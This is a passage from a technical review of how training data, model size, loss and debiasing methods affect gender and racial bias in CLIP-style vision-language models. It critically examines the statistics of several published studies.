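Some researchers have tried to separate the causes of bias by comparing many finished models and looking for what the more biased ones have in common. Others train new models and change one thing at a time. The first approach covers far more models, but public models often differ in training data, size and loss all at once.

Comparisons of finished models also explain only the differences between them. If every dataset linked women with nursing equally strongly, the choice of dataset would explain none of the variation in that bias, even if the bias came entirely from the data. Similarly, comparing models that all use the same loss can't show how much the loss contributes to bias.

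### A regression on 131 models

The largest comparison is *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. It covers nine OpenAI models, 29 models from an earlier study of scale, and 93 others from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection of CLIP-type models. The models have 102 million to 5 billion parameters, and their 26 training datasets range from 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs.

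Every model took the same 26 embedding association tests, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. Each test measures whether the first of two groups is closer to pleasant words or pictures than the second. The pairs of groups are flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, European Americans and African Americans, women and men, and young and old people. The researchers then fitted this regression:

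d = constant + dataset family + architecture family + b₁ · ln(parameters) + b₂ · ln(dataset size) + terms for the kind of test + error

The terms for test type let the average d, and how it changes with model size and dataset size, differ between types of test. The researchers grouped datasets and architectures into families because the fit did not converge when they were treated individually. The coefficients below give the average difference in d from models trained on Conceptual 12M, with the other factors held equal.

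| Training data | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data Filtering Networks | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's private pairs | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| Meta CLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
| Flickr, 15 million pairs | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |

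All of these except the Flickr set pass the study's significance threshold of 0.01. Model size clearly does not (p = 0.59), and no architecture family does either. The study concludes that the dataset matters most and that architecture has minimal impact. But dataset size (p = 0.037) and one of the seven architecture families (p = 0.041) would pass the more common threshold of 0.05, so the case for ruling them out is weaker than the results at 0.01 suggest.

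The table also distinguishes the datasets less clearly than it seems to. Seven of the nine coefficients lie between 0.314 and 0.399, a range smaller than any of their standard errors. The regression mainly shows that Conceptual 12M has low scores, Data Filtering Networks may have high ones, and most other datasets score about the same. The study does not test whether Data Filtering Networks differs from any dataset other than Conceptual 12M.

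Conceptual 12M's low scores have several possible explanations. The study suggests that replacing people's names with a general marker removed some information about social groups. But some of the text tests use names to represent the groups, so a model that has rarely seen names may score low because it doesn't recognise them. Conceptual 12M is also the smallest dataset in the study. The regression adjusts for size, but it assumes that the effect of ln(dataset size) is linear from 12 million pairs to billions.

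A higher d doesn't always mean more bias. The regression uses d with its sign, so a model that moves from −0.5 to 0 on the age test counts as 0.5 higher, although its association has disappeared. A large share of the age results must be negative, since they average 0.007 with a standard deviation of 0.743. Also, 8 of the 26 tests concern flowers and instruments, which aren't social groups.

### Accuracy and the flower test

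The same study compares effect sizes with accuracy on 35 image classification and search tasks. The table shows the correlations, where "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Test | Images only | Text only | Images of groups, text attributes | Text for groups, image attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
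| Women and men | n.s. | −0.27 | −0.51 | n.s. |

For race, the only significant correlation was 0.35, in the image-only test. According to the abstract, models optimised for performance "inadvertently learn to amplify representational biases", but most of the strong correlations come from flowers and instruments. For gender, the more accurate models linked women less strongly with pleasantness relative to men.

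Accuracy probably correlates with the flower and instrument results because nearly everyone shares those associations. The study suggests that consistent training signals strengthen them. A more accurate model also recognises flowers and weapons more reliably, so its scores vary less within each group. Less variation raises d even if the average difference stays the same. People portray women, men and racial groups less consistently, so better recognition needn't shift those scores in one direction.

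This affects how to read the coefficient of 0.608 for Data Filtering Networks. Models trained on that data are among the most accurate, and the regression gives each dataset a single coefficient for all 26 tests, so part of the 0.608 could come from the tests on flowers and instruments. Repeating the regression on only the social tests, with accuracy as a further predictor, would show how much of it concerns people.

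The regression has no term for the training loss, although the sample includes models trained with different losses. OpenCLIP's WebLI models are SigLIP models, which use the sigmoid loss. Their coefficient of 0.387 is close to LAION's 0.333, so there is no sign that the loss has a large effect. But if WebLI's data raised d and the sigmoid loss lowered it, the two effects could offset each other. Separating them would require models trained on WebLI with CLIP's original loss.

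### Predicting a model's gender bias from captions

Girrbach and colleagues tested the link between data and model for individual words, using their gender labels for LAION-400M. They took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that appear at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they did the following:

1. They found every caption with the word whose picture shows only women or only men.
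2. They calculated the share of these pictures that show women.
3. They calculated an effect size from the word's cosine similarities to pictures of women and pictures of men.

They then fitted a straight line from the share in the captions to the bias in the model. R², the fraction of the variation in bias that the line explains, was 0.71 when the probe images came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of probe images. Results were similar across 12 CLIP models. The fit was worse for the So-B-IT words, probably because many are adjectives that also describe things other than people.

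A strong fit is what the mutual-information derivation predicts. If f is the share of women for a word, the ideal gap between pictures of women and pictures of men is

gap = ln( f / (1 − f) ) + constant

where the constant is the same for every word. This curve is nearly straight in the middle and steeper at the ends. Raising f from 50% to 65% adds 0.62 to the gap, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 1.56. Girrbach and colleagues tried curved fits too, and these raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so the shape of the line explains little of what is left.

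R² measures how well the captions predict which words lean towards women and by how much relative to other words, so the result does not mean that data causes 60–70% of CLIP's gender bias. If a model doubled every gap in its training data, R² would still be 1, because a steeper line would fit perfectly. A high R² therefore doesn't show whether a model reflects the gaps in its captions or exaggerates them. Any gendered words on the list, such as "actress", would also raise R² without involving a stereotype.

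The fit also doesn't prove that these particular captions produced the bias. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the test with two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B. For each word, they generated 100 pictures of a single person and counted the women. The LAION-400M captions predicted these results about as well, with R² values of 0.63 and 0.64. Captions from similar web pages probably contain much the same associations, so counts from one collection can predict the behaviour of a model trained on another.

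Still, the training data is a much more likely cause than the alternatives. CLIP starts from random weights and its loss has no term for gender, so a model could hardly learn from anything but the data which of 2,261 words to associate more with women. It is unclear how much the training process changes the strength of each association.

Some of the unexplained 30–40% is probably measurement error. If a word has 100 usable captions and half show women, the estimated share has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and many rarer words have fewer usable captions. The gender classifier also makes mistakes. Another part may come from indirect links between words, which Girrbach and colleagues leave for future work. If "stethoscope" often appears in captions with "nurse", and "nurse" often appears with women, a model may link stethoscopes with women more strongly than the captions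 containing "stethoscope" would suggest. Girrbach and colleagues also mention the optimiser and how data is sampled during training as possible influences.

For race, the results were inconclusive because too few words appear often enough with people who aren't white. Black people make up only about 7% of the people detected in LAION-400M. If a word with 100 captions followed the overall mix, it would come with roughly seven pictures of Black people and fewer of smaller groups, which is too few to estimate an association reliably. Girrbach and colleagues suggest studying race in controlled experiments with rebalanced data instead.

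### Does more data make a model more or less biased?

Berg and colleagues concluded in 2022 that larger training sets are associated with less gender bias. They measured MaxSkew for gender among the top 1,000 faces. It was between 0.185 and 0.233 for four OpenAI models trained on 400 million pairs, between 0.206 and 0.259 for four CLIP and SLIP models trained on 15 million, and 0.292 for a model trained on 5.6 million captioned images and videos. But the three training sets come from different sources, only one model was trained on the smallest, and the first two ranges overlap.

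*Conceptual Captions*, which supplied the images in that smallest set, replaces names much as Conceptual 12M does. Yet the model trained on it had the highest gender skew in this comparison, while Conceptual 12M had the lowest effect sizes in the regression on 131 models. How biased small, name-free datasets appear therefore seems to depend on the test.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports the opposite trend for crime labels. Models labelled portraits from the Chicago Face Database as "human being" or as one of several demeaning or criminal alternatives. A model trained on LAION-400M chose "human being" for 18.6% of the faces, and one trained on the English part of LAION-5B (LAION-2B) chose it for 9.4%. With the larger dataset, the share of Black women labelled "criminal" rose from 21.2% to 41.3%, and the average probability of that label for Black men rose from 0.22 to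 0.65. This near tripling is hard to dismiss, even though uniform portraits can exaggerate such shifts. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Birhane and colleagues reported similar results in 2024, including for Latino men.

A third study, *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024), measured whether models judge faces as people do. It used 1,004 computer-generated faces that people had rated on 34 attributes, from hair colour to trustworthiness. For each face, the researchers subtracted its similarity to a text such as "a photo of someone who is shy" from its similarity to the opposite text, then correlated the resulting ranking with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means the model ranks the faces exactly as people do.

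The study covered 43 models. Of these, 27 cover every combination of three encoders, three dataset sizes and three lengths of training, so their effects can be separated. Dataset size had a significant effect, while encoder size and length of training did not. The table shows average correlations with human ratings for some of the attributes.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million | 2 billion |
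|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

According to the abstract, human-like impressions of attributes that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerge only with the largest dataset. This holds for trustworthiness, but the correlation for sexuality was already 0.30 with the smallest dataset, and the correlation for intelligence stopped rising at 400 million pairs. The 80-million set is a subset of the 2-billion set, so comparing the two best isolates the effect of size. From the smaller set to the larger, the correlation rose significantly for 18 attributes and fell for one, alertness.

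Agreement among people about an attribute is a much stronger predictor than dataset size of how closely the models match human ratings. Across attributes, this agreement correlates at 0.72 to 0.76 with how closely the models match people. In a regression on these 27 models, going from 80 million to 2 billion pairs raises the expected correlation with human ratings by only about 0.08. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that models learn the impressions a society shares most consistently. But part of the link arises because no model can closely match ratings that are mostly noise, and because people agree most about visible attributes such as age and happiness, which are also easier for a model to learn.

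In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs. They tested two encoder sizes on two photo sets, FairFace and PATA, which shows people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. The labels concerned crime, warmth ("communion") and competence or power ("agency"). They measured skew, the relative difference between the rates at which a model applies a label to two groups. If the model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5.

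In the paper's results, 14 of 24 skews rose with the larger LAION set and 10 fell, which is about what chance would produce, although the paper states that every bias measure got worse. Among crime labels, 6 of 8 skews rose, compared with 8 of 16 for the other labels. The larger dataset seems to have made crime labels more unequal, even though the share of all people who received one stayed the same or fell slightly.

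Relative differences are also unstable when a label is rare. The large OpenCLIP model trained on 2 billion pairs gave 3% of FairFace portraits a crime label, with a gender skew of 2.65. With equal numbers of men and women, that means roughly 4.7% of one gender and 1.3% of the other got the label, so changing the lower rate by a few tenths of a percentage point would change the skew a lot.

The evidence on encoder size is clearer, at least for OpenCLIP. The larger encoder had a higher skew in 18 of 24 comparisons, a lower one in four and the same in two. For OpenAI's models, the larger encoder had a higher skew in only half of the 12 comparisons. The OpenCLIP result conflicts with the regression on 131 models, which found no significant effect of model size. But the regression used average similarities to pleasant and unpleasant things, while Al Sahili and colleagues used the single highest-scoring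 label. A small change in similarity can change that label.

They also conclude that the source of the data is the main driver of bias. They write in the abstract that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's reduces gender bias and increases racial bias, but their results mostly show the opposite. When both models were trained on 400 million pairs, the LAION model had a higher gender skew in 8 of 12 comparisons and a higher racial skew in only 5. The source does seem to affect bias, but whether it raises or lowers it depends on the label, the photo set and the encoder.

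Put side by side, the four studies disagree less than their conclusions do:

| Study | Datasets compared | What it measured | Result with more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | 5.6, 15 and 400 million pairs, different sources | Gender balance of top-ranked faces | More balanced |
| *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* | LAION-400M and LAION-2B | Crime labels for portraits | More common for Black people |
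| Wolfe and colleagues | 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs | Agreement with people's impressions of faces | Closer agreement |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | LAION-400M and LAION-2B | Relative gaps in label rates | Mixed, except for crime |

The results of Berg and colleagues and of Wolfe and colleagues are compatible. A model can agree more with people about which faces look trustworthy and still return equal numbers of men and women, because the differences in how trustworthy faces look may lie within each gender. LAION-2B also used a looser filter than LAION-400M, so comparing them does not test the effect of size alone.

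In theory, more data could either reduce or increase a model's bias. More image-text pairs give a model better estimates of how captions describe each group. If a small model's skew comes from poor estimates, more data should reduce it, but if the captions themselves contain a stereotype, more data should help the model learn it. In models trained only on Google's WebLI, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that training on more examples did not reduce the models' preference for one gender on pictures of random objects, and it strengthened the association between gender and occupation. Longer training had no significant effect in the grid of 27 models, possibly because those runs started at 3 billion examples, while the WebLI runs had at most a billion.

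### Changing the data

Experiments that change the training data and then retrain the model give much stronger evidence of cause. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 models this way. Their method gives each image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the dataset, and chooses the weights to satisfy two conditions:

|E[ q · (s − π) ]| ≤ ε₁

|E[ q · (s − π) · y ]| ≤ ε₂

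Here E is the average over the dataset, s is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, π is the target share of women, y is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation, and the two ε are small tolerances. The first condition balances the genders, and the two conditions together remove the link between gender and the occupation.

The earlier example had 90 nurses among 500 women and 10 among 500 men. Dropping 80 of the female nurses and 80 men who aren't nurses leaves 420 people of each gender, with 10 nurses in each group. Both conditions now hold exactly, but the number of nurses has fallen from 100 to 20. In WebLI, the method removed only about 10% of the pairs, partly because most pairs don't concern people and occupations.

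Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced only gender and occupations in one version of the dataset. In another, they also removed links between gender and "proxies", which are related things such as computers and briefcases. They included proxies because a model could still link pilots with men through cockpits, if cockpits look like machines and other captions link machines with men.

| | Preference for one gender on random objects | Association of gender with occupations |
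|---|---|---|
| Balancing gender and occupations | Fell | Fell |
| Balancing proxies too | Fell further, especially in some larger settings | Fell less |
| Balanced data only at the end of training | Almost as effective | Effect depended on time spent on balanced data |

The proxies probably weakened the effect on occupations because the method could not satisfy all the conditions at once. The last row comes from runs that switched datasets partway through. The data used last in training had a large influence on the general preference for "man" over "woman", even if it made up only 10% of training. The association between gender and occupations changed gradually with the time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A likely reason for the difference is that the general preference is one simple tendency, while the links between gender and many occupations involve many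 words and kinds of picture.

Balancing the training data did not make the models measurably worse at telling men from women. It improved image classification on average but made image search worse. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to the loss of pictures of people. ImageNet contains few people, while over 40% of COCO's images show them.

"CLIP the Bias" then trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples of better-filtered WebLI data, one with balancing (including proxies) and one without. To measure bias, it showed each model pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and had the model choose the better match for an occupation. The score is the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

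| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP (whole scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A score of 38.8 means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and 29.9 means 65%. Changing the data reduced the bias, which is direct evidence that the data contributes to it, but 72–88% of the largest gap remained. The balanced data could still contain indirect links, unlisted words and people whom the automatic labels missed, so the remaining gap doesn't measure how much the loss or architecture contributes. The proxies may also have weakened the effect, as they did in the smaller models.

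This time, ImageNet accuracy rose with balancing, from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with a correct caption in the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. The data was better filtered, the loss was new and training was longer, so it is unclear which of these changes prevented a repeat of the earlier damage to image search.

Google DeepMind later used this kind of balancing for SigLIP 2. The model shows a much weaker preference for one gender on random objects, which fits the finding that balancing works well for general preferences, but its new losses and language mix could also have contributed.

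### The loss as a cause

There is much less evidence about how the loss affects bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained models with both the softmax and the sigmoid loss, but they measured occupational bias differently for the two because SigLIP's scores are not calibrated probabilities. They had also changed the data filter, so their results can't be used to compare the losses. Five of Wolfe and colleagues' 43 models have an extra loss for filling in hidden parts of images, but those five also had extra training on pictures of faces.

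Berg and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and SLIP is still the best available, because both models were trained on the same 15 million Flickr pairs. Their results also include OpenAI's CLIP models, so we can compare the effect of changing the loss with the effect of changing the data on the same test. The table shows the change in MaxSkew for gender.

| Change | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| From the Flickr pairs to OpenAI's 400 million, both with CLIP's loss | −0.026 | −0.053 |
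| From CLIP's loss to SLIP's, both with the Flickr pairs | −0.028 | −0.049 |

The two changes had almost the same effect. On NDKL, the other measure, the smaller encoder improved by 0.012 with the new data and got worse by 0.002 with the new loss, while the larger one improved by 0.029 with the new data and 0.046 with the new loss. These results don't support the idea that the dataset always matters more than the loss, but they are also only weak evidence for the opposite, since each figure comes from a single pair of models. The models compared in the first row also differ in other parts of their training, such as batch size, which was eight times as large for OpenAI's models.

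The claim that data matters most for bias rests mainly on studies that did not vary the loss separately. The evidence best supports data as the source of biased associations, because the captions predict which words a model links with women or men, and balancing the data weakens those links. Few studies have tested how strongly different losses pass the same associations on to a model.

A direct test would train the same encoder on two datasets with two losses and repeat each combination at least three times to measure random variation, which requires at least 12 runs. If training ran as fast as the 2021 CLIP runs on the Flickr pairs, comparing softmax and sigmoid losses would take about 11 days on 64 graphics processors.

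## Reusing and debiasing trained encoders

Training a CLIP model from scratch costs more than most developers can spend, so they build on an encoder that is already trained. Associations in that encoder may or may not carry over into search results, a chatbot's answers or generated images. Researchers have tried several methods of removing them.

| Use | Part reused | What the developer adds | Where bias can be measured again |
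|---|---|---|---|
| Search and zero-shot labels | Both encoders | Nothing | Ranked images, chosen labels |
| Language model that takes pictures | Image encoder | A connector and a language model | The connector's output, answers, captions |
| Image generator such as Stable Diffusion | Text encoder | A network that draws the picture | Generated pictures |

The connector is a small network that converts image embeddings into the kind of input a language model receives for words. CLIP's similarity scores can also guide an image generator, as in the experiment that changed portraits to match "an American person".

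### From the encoder to a language model's answers

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether more biased encoders lead to more biased language models. They measured bias in 29 CLIP models that differ in architecture, dataset size and length of training. From these they picked ten with similar general accuracy (60–65%) but different levels of bias, and did the following with each:

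1. They froze the encoder and Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft.
2. They trained a two-layer connector between them, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions about pictures.
3. They tested the combined model on questions and captions for COCO photographs, using the gender and skin colour labels that Zhao and colleagues had collected.

Before step 1, they measured each encoder's MaxSkew on FairFace and how evenly it matched captions to different groups' pictures. For the second measure, they found how often the correct caption was in the top five for each group, converted these rates into shares p that sum to one, and compared them with equal shares:

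disparity = Σ p_g · ln( p_g · n )

Here n is the number of groups, and a disparity of zero means the encoder does equally well for all of them. After training the connector, they applied the same formula to answer accuracy and caption quality. They also calculated LIC for the captions and a similar measure of bias amplification for the answers.

Ramos and colleagues calculated 28 rank correlations between encoders' biases and those of the combined models, and none was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between an encoder's ethnicity bias and the combined model's skin-tone bias. The direction of a gap did not always carry over. For example, an encoder that matched captions better for lighter-skinned people did not always lead to a model that answered questions about them better.

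Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about three times in ten. But a very strong link on every measure would probably have produced several significant results among the 28.

### Do the encoders become alike?

Ramos and colleagues suggest that training the connector for a frozen language model forces every encoder's output into the same form, which erases the differences between encoders. To test this, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of pictures in a photo set, once for each model, and then compared the models' lists of similarities using the same measure. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 at the connector's output. They conclude that bias in the encoder is "largely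 irrelevant" to bias in the later task.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity is high for any two lists of numbers that are all large and nearly equal. For example, if one model gives three pairs of pictures similarities of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and another gives them 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90, the models rank the pairs in opposite order, yet the cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.999. A connector that pushes all embeddings closer together could therefore raise the score without making the models agree more. Subtracting each list's average first would avoid this.

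Even if the ten combined models really converge, they could all have the same stereotype, either because every encoder had it or because the models share a language model and the connector's training data. Ramos and colleagues also cite earlier work on image models, in which pretraining bias affected the later task only if the second-stage data was scarce or itself biased.

### Less biased overall, more biased on guitars

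The choice of images also affects which encoder looks least biased. Ramos and colleagues sorted PHASE, a set of 4,614 photographs of people, into groups of similar images and kept five groups whose images all 29 encoders placed together. They then compared each encoder's gender bias within each group to its bias on the whole set.

| Pictures | Rank correlation with overall gender bias |
|---|---|
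| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 |
| Music | 0.29 |
| Walking | 0.16 |
| Sports | −0.01 |
| Guitars | −0.12 |

Only the first correlation is significant. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because a group could have as few as 100 pictures. With 50 pictures of each gender, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of seven percentage points. Still, a developer who wants an encoder for a music website should test it on pictures of musicians.

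### Why search gives a different result

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* reports an average rank correlation of 0.83 between bias in the embeddings and bias in search results. It tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2 without any retraining. One of its experiments has these steps:

1. Take 1,000 portraits of one group, such as Black women, including blends of faces within the group.
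2. Use a single-category association test to score each portrait's closeness to 25 very positive and 25 very negative words, each placed in neutral sentences.
3. Retrieve the 500 sentences most similar to the portrait from a list built on 20,000 words, and average people's ratings of how pleasant those words are.
4. Correlate the two scores across the 1,000 portraits.

A high correlation is partly a result of this design, because both scores come from the same similarities between portraits and sentences. The correlation was lower for some groups, at 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men in searches for images with BLIP-2. Of the study's 114 analyses, 42 are baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The average correlations in the four experiments on social bias range from 0.78 to 0.91.

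The study also concludes that larger models pass on more bias, but its evidence for a general trend is weak because it compares only two sizes of one model. For portraits of white women, the correlation was 0.78 with the smaller CLIP and 0.88 with the larger one.

| | Ramos and colleagues | *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Later task | Answering questions, writing captions | Search |
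| Training after the encoder | A connector | None |
| What each correlation compares | Ten models with one another | Images or texts within one model |
| Result | No significant correlation | 0.83 on average |

These results are compatible. Within one encoder, a portrait that lies close to negative words will retrieve negative words, but a more biased encoder does not necessarily lead to a more biased chatbot. A study could connect the two findings by scoring each portrait's associations in an encoder, having the attached language model describe the same portrait, and correlating the associations with the descriptions across portraits. This would show whether the associations pass through the connector to the language model, even if differences between encoders do not.

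### Learned prompt words

Balancing the training data requires retraining the model, so other methods alter a finished one. Berg and colleagues leave both encoders unchanged and put two learned "words" in front of every search query. These are lists of numbers in the form the text encoder uses for words, and they need not correspond to anything in English. Training works as follows:

1. CLIP compares a FairFace portrait with ten queries, such as "a photo of a smart person", each with the learned words in front.
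2. A small second network, the adversary, tries to guess the person's gender from the ten similarities.
3. The adversary adjusts itself to guess better, while the training program adjusts the learned words to make it guess worse.
4. The program also trains the learned words with CLIP's contrastive loss on captioned Flickr30K photographs, so that queries still find the right images.

Without the last step, the learned words could defeat the adversary by making every query useless. The table shows how much this matters for ViT-B/16. Recall is the share of Flickr30K searches that return the correct image in the top five.

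| Learned words trained with | Gender MaxSkew | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No learned words | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| Adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 90.6% |
| Both | 0.113 | 88.5% |

With equal target shares, the drop from 0.233 to 0.113 means the more common gender fell from about 63% of the top faces to 56%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 1%. Recall rose only because the learned words were also trained on Flickr30K captions. Compared with learned words that had the same training without the adversary, reducing bias lowered recall by 2.1 points. The procedure takes about three hours on one graphics processor, and stored image embeddings remain usable.

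The benefit carried over unevenly to other face datasets. Words learned on FairFace reduced MaxSkew on UTKFace by 37% but raised NDKL there by 17%. Words learned on UTKFace reduced MaxSkew on FairFace by only 8%.

Berg and colleagues also found that training against gender alone reduced racial MaxSkew by 40%. However, the gender results in the same comparison match those of the adversary-only version, which had lost a quarter of its recall. A random ranking has almost no skew for any attribute, so part of the racial improvement may come from the model matching images to queries less accurately.

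### Removing the dimensions most tied to gender

CLIP-clip, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no training. It deletes some of the numbers in each embedding:

1. Encode a set of images labelled as showing only men, only women, or neither.
2. For each position in the embedding, estimate the mutual information between the number there and the gender label.
3. Delete the 100 positions with the highest values, out of about 500.
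4. Delete the same positions from every text embedding, and calculate cosine similarities from what is left.

The table uses the same bias score as the SCAN experiment. A score of zero means the top ten images include as many of only men as of only women. Recall is the share of searches that rank the correct image first.

| Test images | Bias before | Bias after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
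| COCO, 1,000 images | 0.265 | 0.206 | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| COCO, 5,000 images | 0.213 | 0.161 | 28.7% | 27.3% |
| Flickr30K | 0.359 | 0.295 | 67.2% | 63.9% |

On Flickr30K, men's share of these images fell from 68% to 65%. For occupations, the average difference in similarity between pictures of men and women fell by 42%, although it grew for "doctor" and "police officer". Deleting 400 positions instead of 100 reduced recall on the smaller COCO set to 11.3%.

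CLIP-clip works only if some positions hold much more information about gender than others. CLIP's loss does not encourage this concentration, because rotating all image and text embeddings together spreads the same information over different positions but leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. If gender information were spread evenly, deleting a fifth of the positions would remove a fifth of it along with a fifth of all other information, and the ranking would hardly change.

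The positions CLIP-clip selects also depend on the labelled images. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the ViT-B/32 model. Choosing positions with FairFace reduced gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.138 to 0.107, while choosing them with UTKFace raised it to 0.253. Separately, in *FairCLIP*, Wang, Zhang and Sang (2022) chose the positions with CelebA, another set of faces. On their own measure, gender bias fell slightly on CelebA, from 2.87 to 2.70, but rose on FairFace, from 2.63 to 3.84.

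### Why correcting one side can leave a mismatch

The similarity between two embeddings is a sum of contributions from different directions in the embedding space. The direction that separates "man" from "woman" in text embeddings may differ from the one that separates men from women in image embeddings.

Suppose pictures of men score 0.014 higher than pictures of women on the word "boss", with 0.010 of the gap coming from the text direction and 0.004 from other differences between the pictures. Removing the text direction leaves a gap of 0.004. But if the contributions are 0.010 and −0.008, the original gap is 0.002, and the same correction leaves a gap of −0.008, which is four times as large and favours women.

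Correcting only the image embeddings causes a different problem. For example, the text "a photo of a woman" might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), where the first number represents gender and the second everything else. A picture with gender removed has the embedding (0, 1), so it scores 0.8 with this text and 1.0 with a neutral text, such as "a photo of a person", at (0, 1). "Person" would then score higher than "woman" for every picture of a woman.

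### Adjusting images and texts together

Zhang and colleagues try to remove matching amounts of bias from CLIP's image and text embeddings. They freeze CLIP and train a small module to estimate the gender information in an embedding, then subtract that estimate from the embedding. The training data combines an image of a face with a matching description, such as "a photo of a female person", and the same description with the gender swapped.

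1. The module estimates the gender part of the image embedding and of the text embedding.
2. An alignment loss compares the image's gender part with recent images, and the text's gender part with recent texts. It rewards the module when the two patterns of similarity match.
3. A second loss takes either the original or the swapped text at random, subtracts its gender part, and rewards the result for matching images as the original text did. The two texts become more alike but keep their other content.
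4. A similar loss keeps the corrected images matched to the right texts.

The table compares this method with two others on the ViT-B/16 model. Biased-prompts, an earlier method, corrects only texts, by removing the directions between phrases such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". The first three columns give gender MaxSkew. CLIP-clip and the joint method were trained on FairFace, so the other two photo sets show whether the correction carries over. Recall is again for the top five.

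| Method | FairFace | UTKFace | FACET | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr image search recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 68.0% | 83.0% |
| Biased-prompts | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.1% | 86.1% |
| Joint adjustment | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.1% | 84.3% |

The joint method had the lowest bias on all three photo sets, but it cut MaxSkew by 63% on FairFace's cropped faces and by only 7% on FACET's full-body photographs. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor measure of how much performance the method loses on pictures of people.

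The alignment loss mattered less for gender than for other attributes. Without it, gender MaxSkew was 0.095 on FairFace and slightly lower on FACET than with the loss. For race, MaxSkew fell from 0.528 to 0.353 with alignment but only to 0.492 without. For age, leaving out alignment made bias worse than in the original model.

### A correction from a formula

One of the strongest recent methods comes from *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, published in March 2026. It needs neither training nor labelled photographs:

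1. A language model such as GPT-5 rewrites a query for each group, for example as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a man doctor".
2. Averaging each group's text embeddings and subtracting one average from the other gives a gender direction.
3. The method splits every embedding, image or text, into a part along this direction and the rest.
4. It shrinks the first part without removing it entirely, then rescales the embedding to length one.

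The amount of shrinking balances two losses. If a is the length of the gender part before correction, b the length of the rest, and x the length of the gender part afterwards, the solution satisfies

x/a = (1 − similarity to the original embedding) / (1 − b)

The left side is the share of the gender part that remains. The right side is how far the embedding moves, as a share of how far full removal would move it. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the method keeps 40% of the gender part. The corrected embedding has a similarity of 0.92 to the original, compared with 0.80 after full removal.

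When the gender part is small, the formula keeps about 38% of it. Correcting one side therefore reduces the gender direction's contribution to the similarity to about 38% of its original value, and correcting both reduces it to about 15%. Gender MaxSkew on Flickr30K followed the same order, falling from 0.203 to about 0.13 with either side corrected and 0.118 with both. Since this much skew remains, much of it seems to come from things other than the gender direction, such as clothing or setting.

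| Method, Flickr30K | Gender MaxSkew | Correct image in top five |
|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-L/14) | 0.203 | 91.0% |
| Learned prompt words | 0.129 | 87.2% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% |
| Formula | 0.118 | 90.4% |

The formula reduces bias about as much as CLIP-clip and loses far less accuracy. It guarantees a limit on how far an embedding can move but, as the paper acknowledges, does not guarantee accuracy on any particular task.

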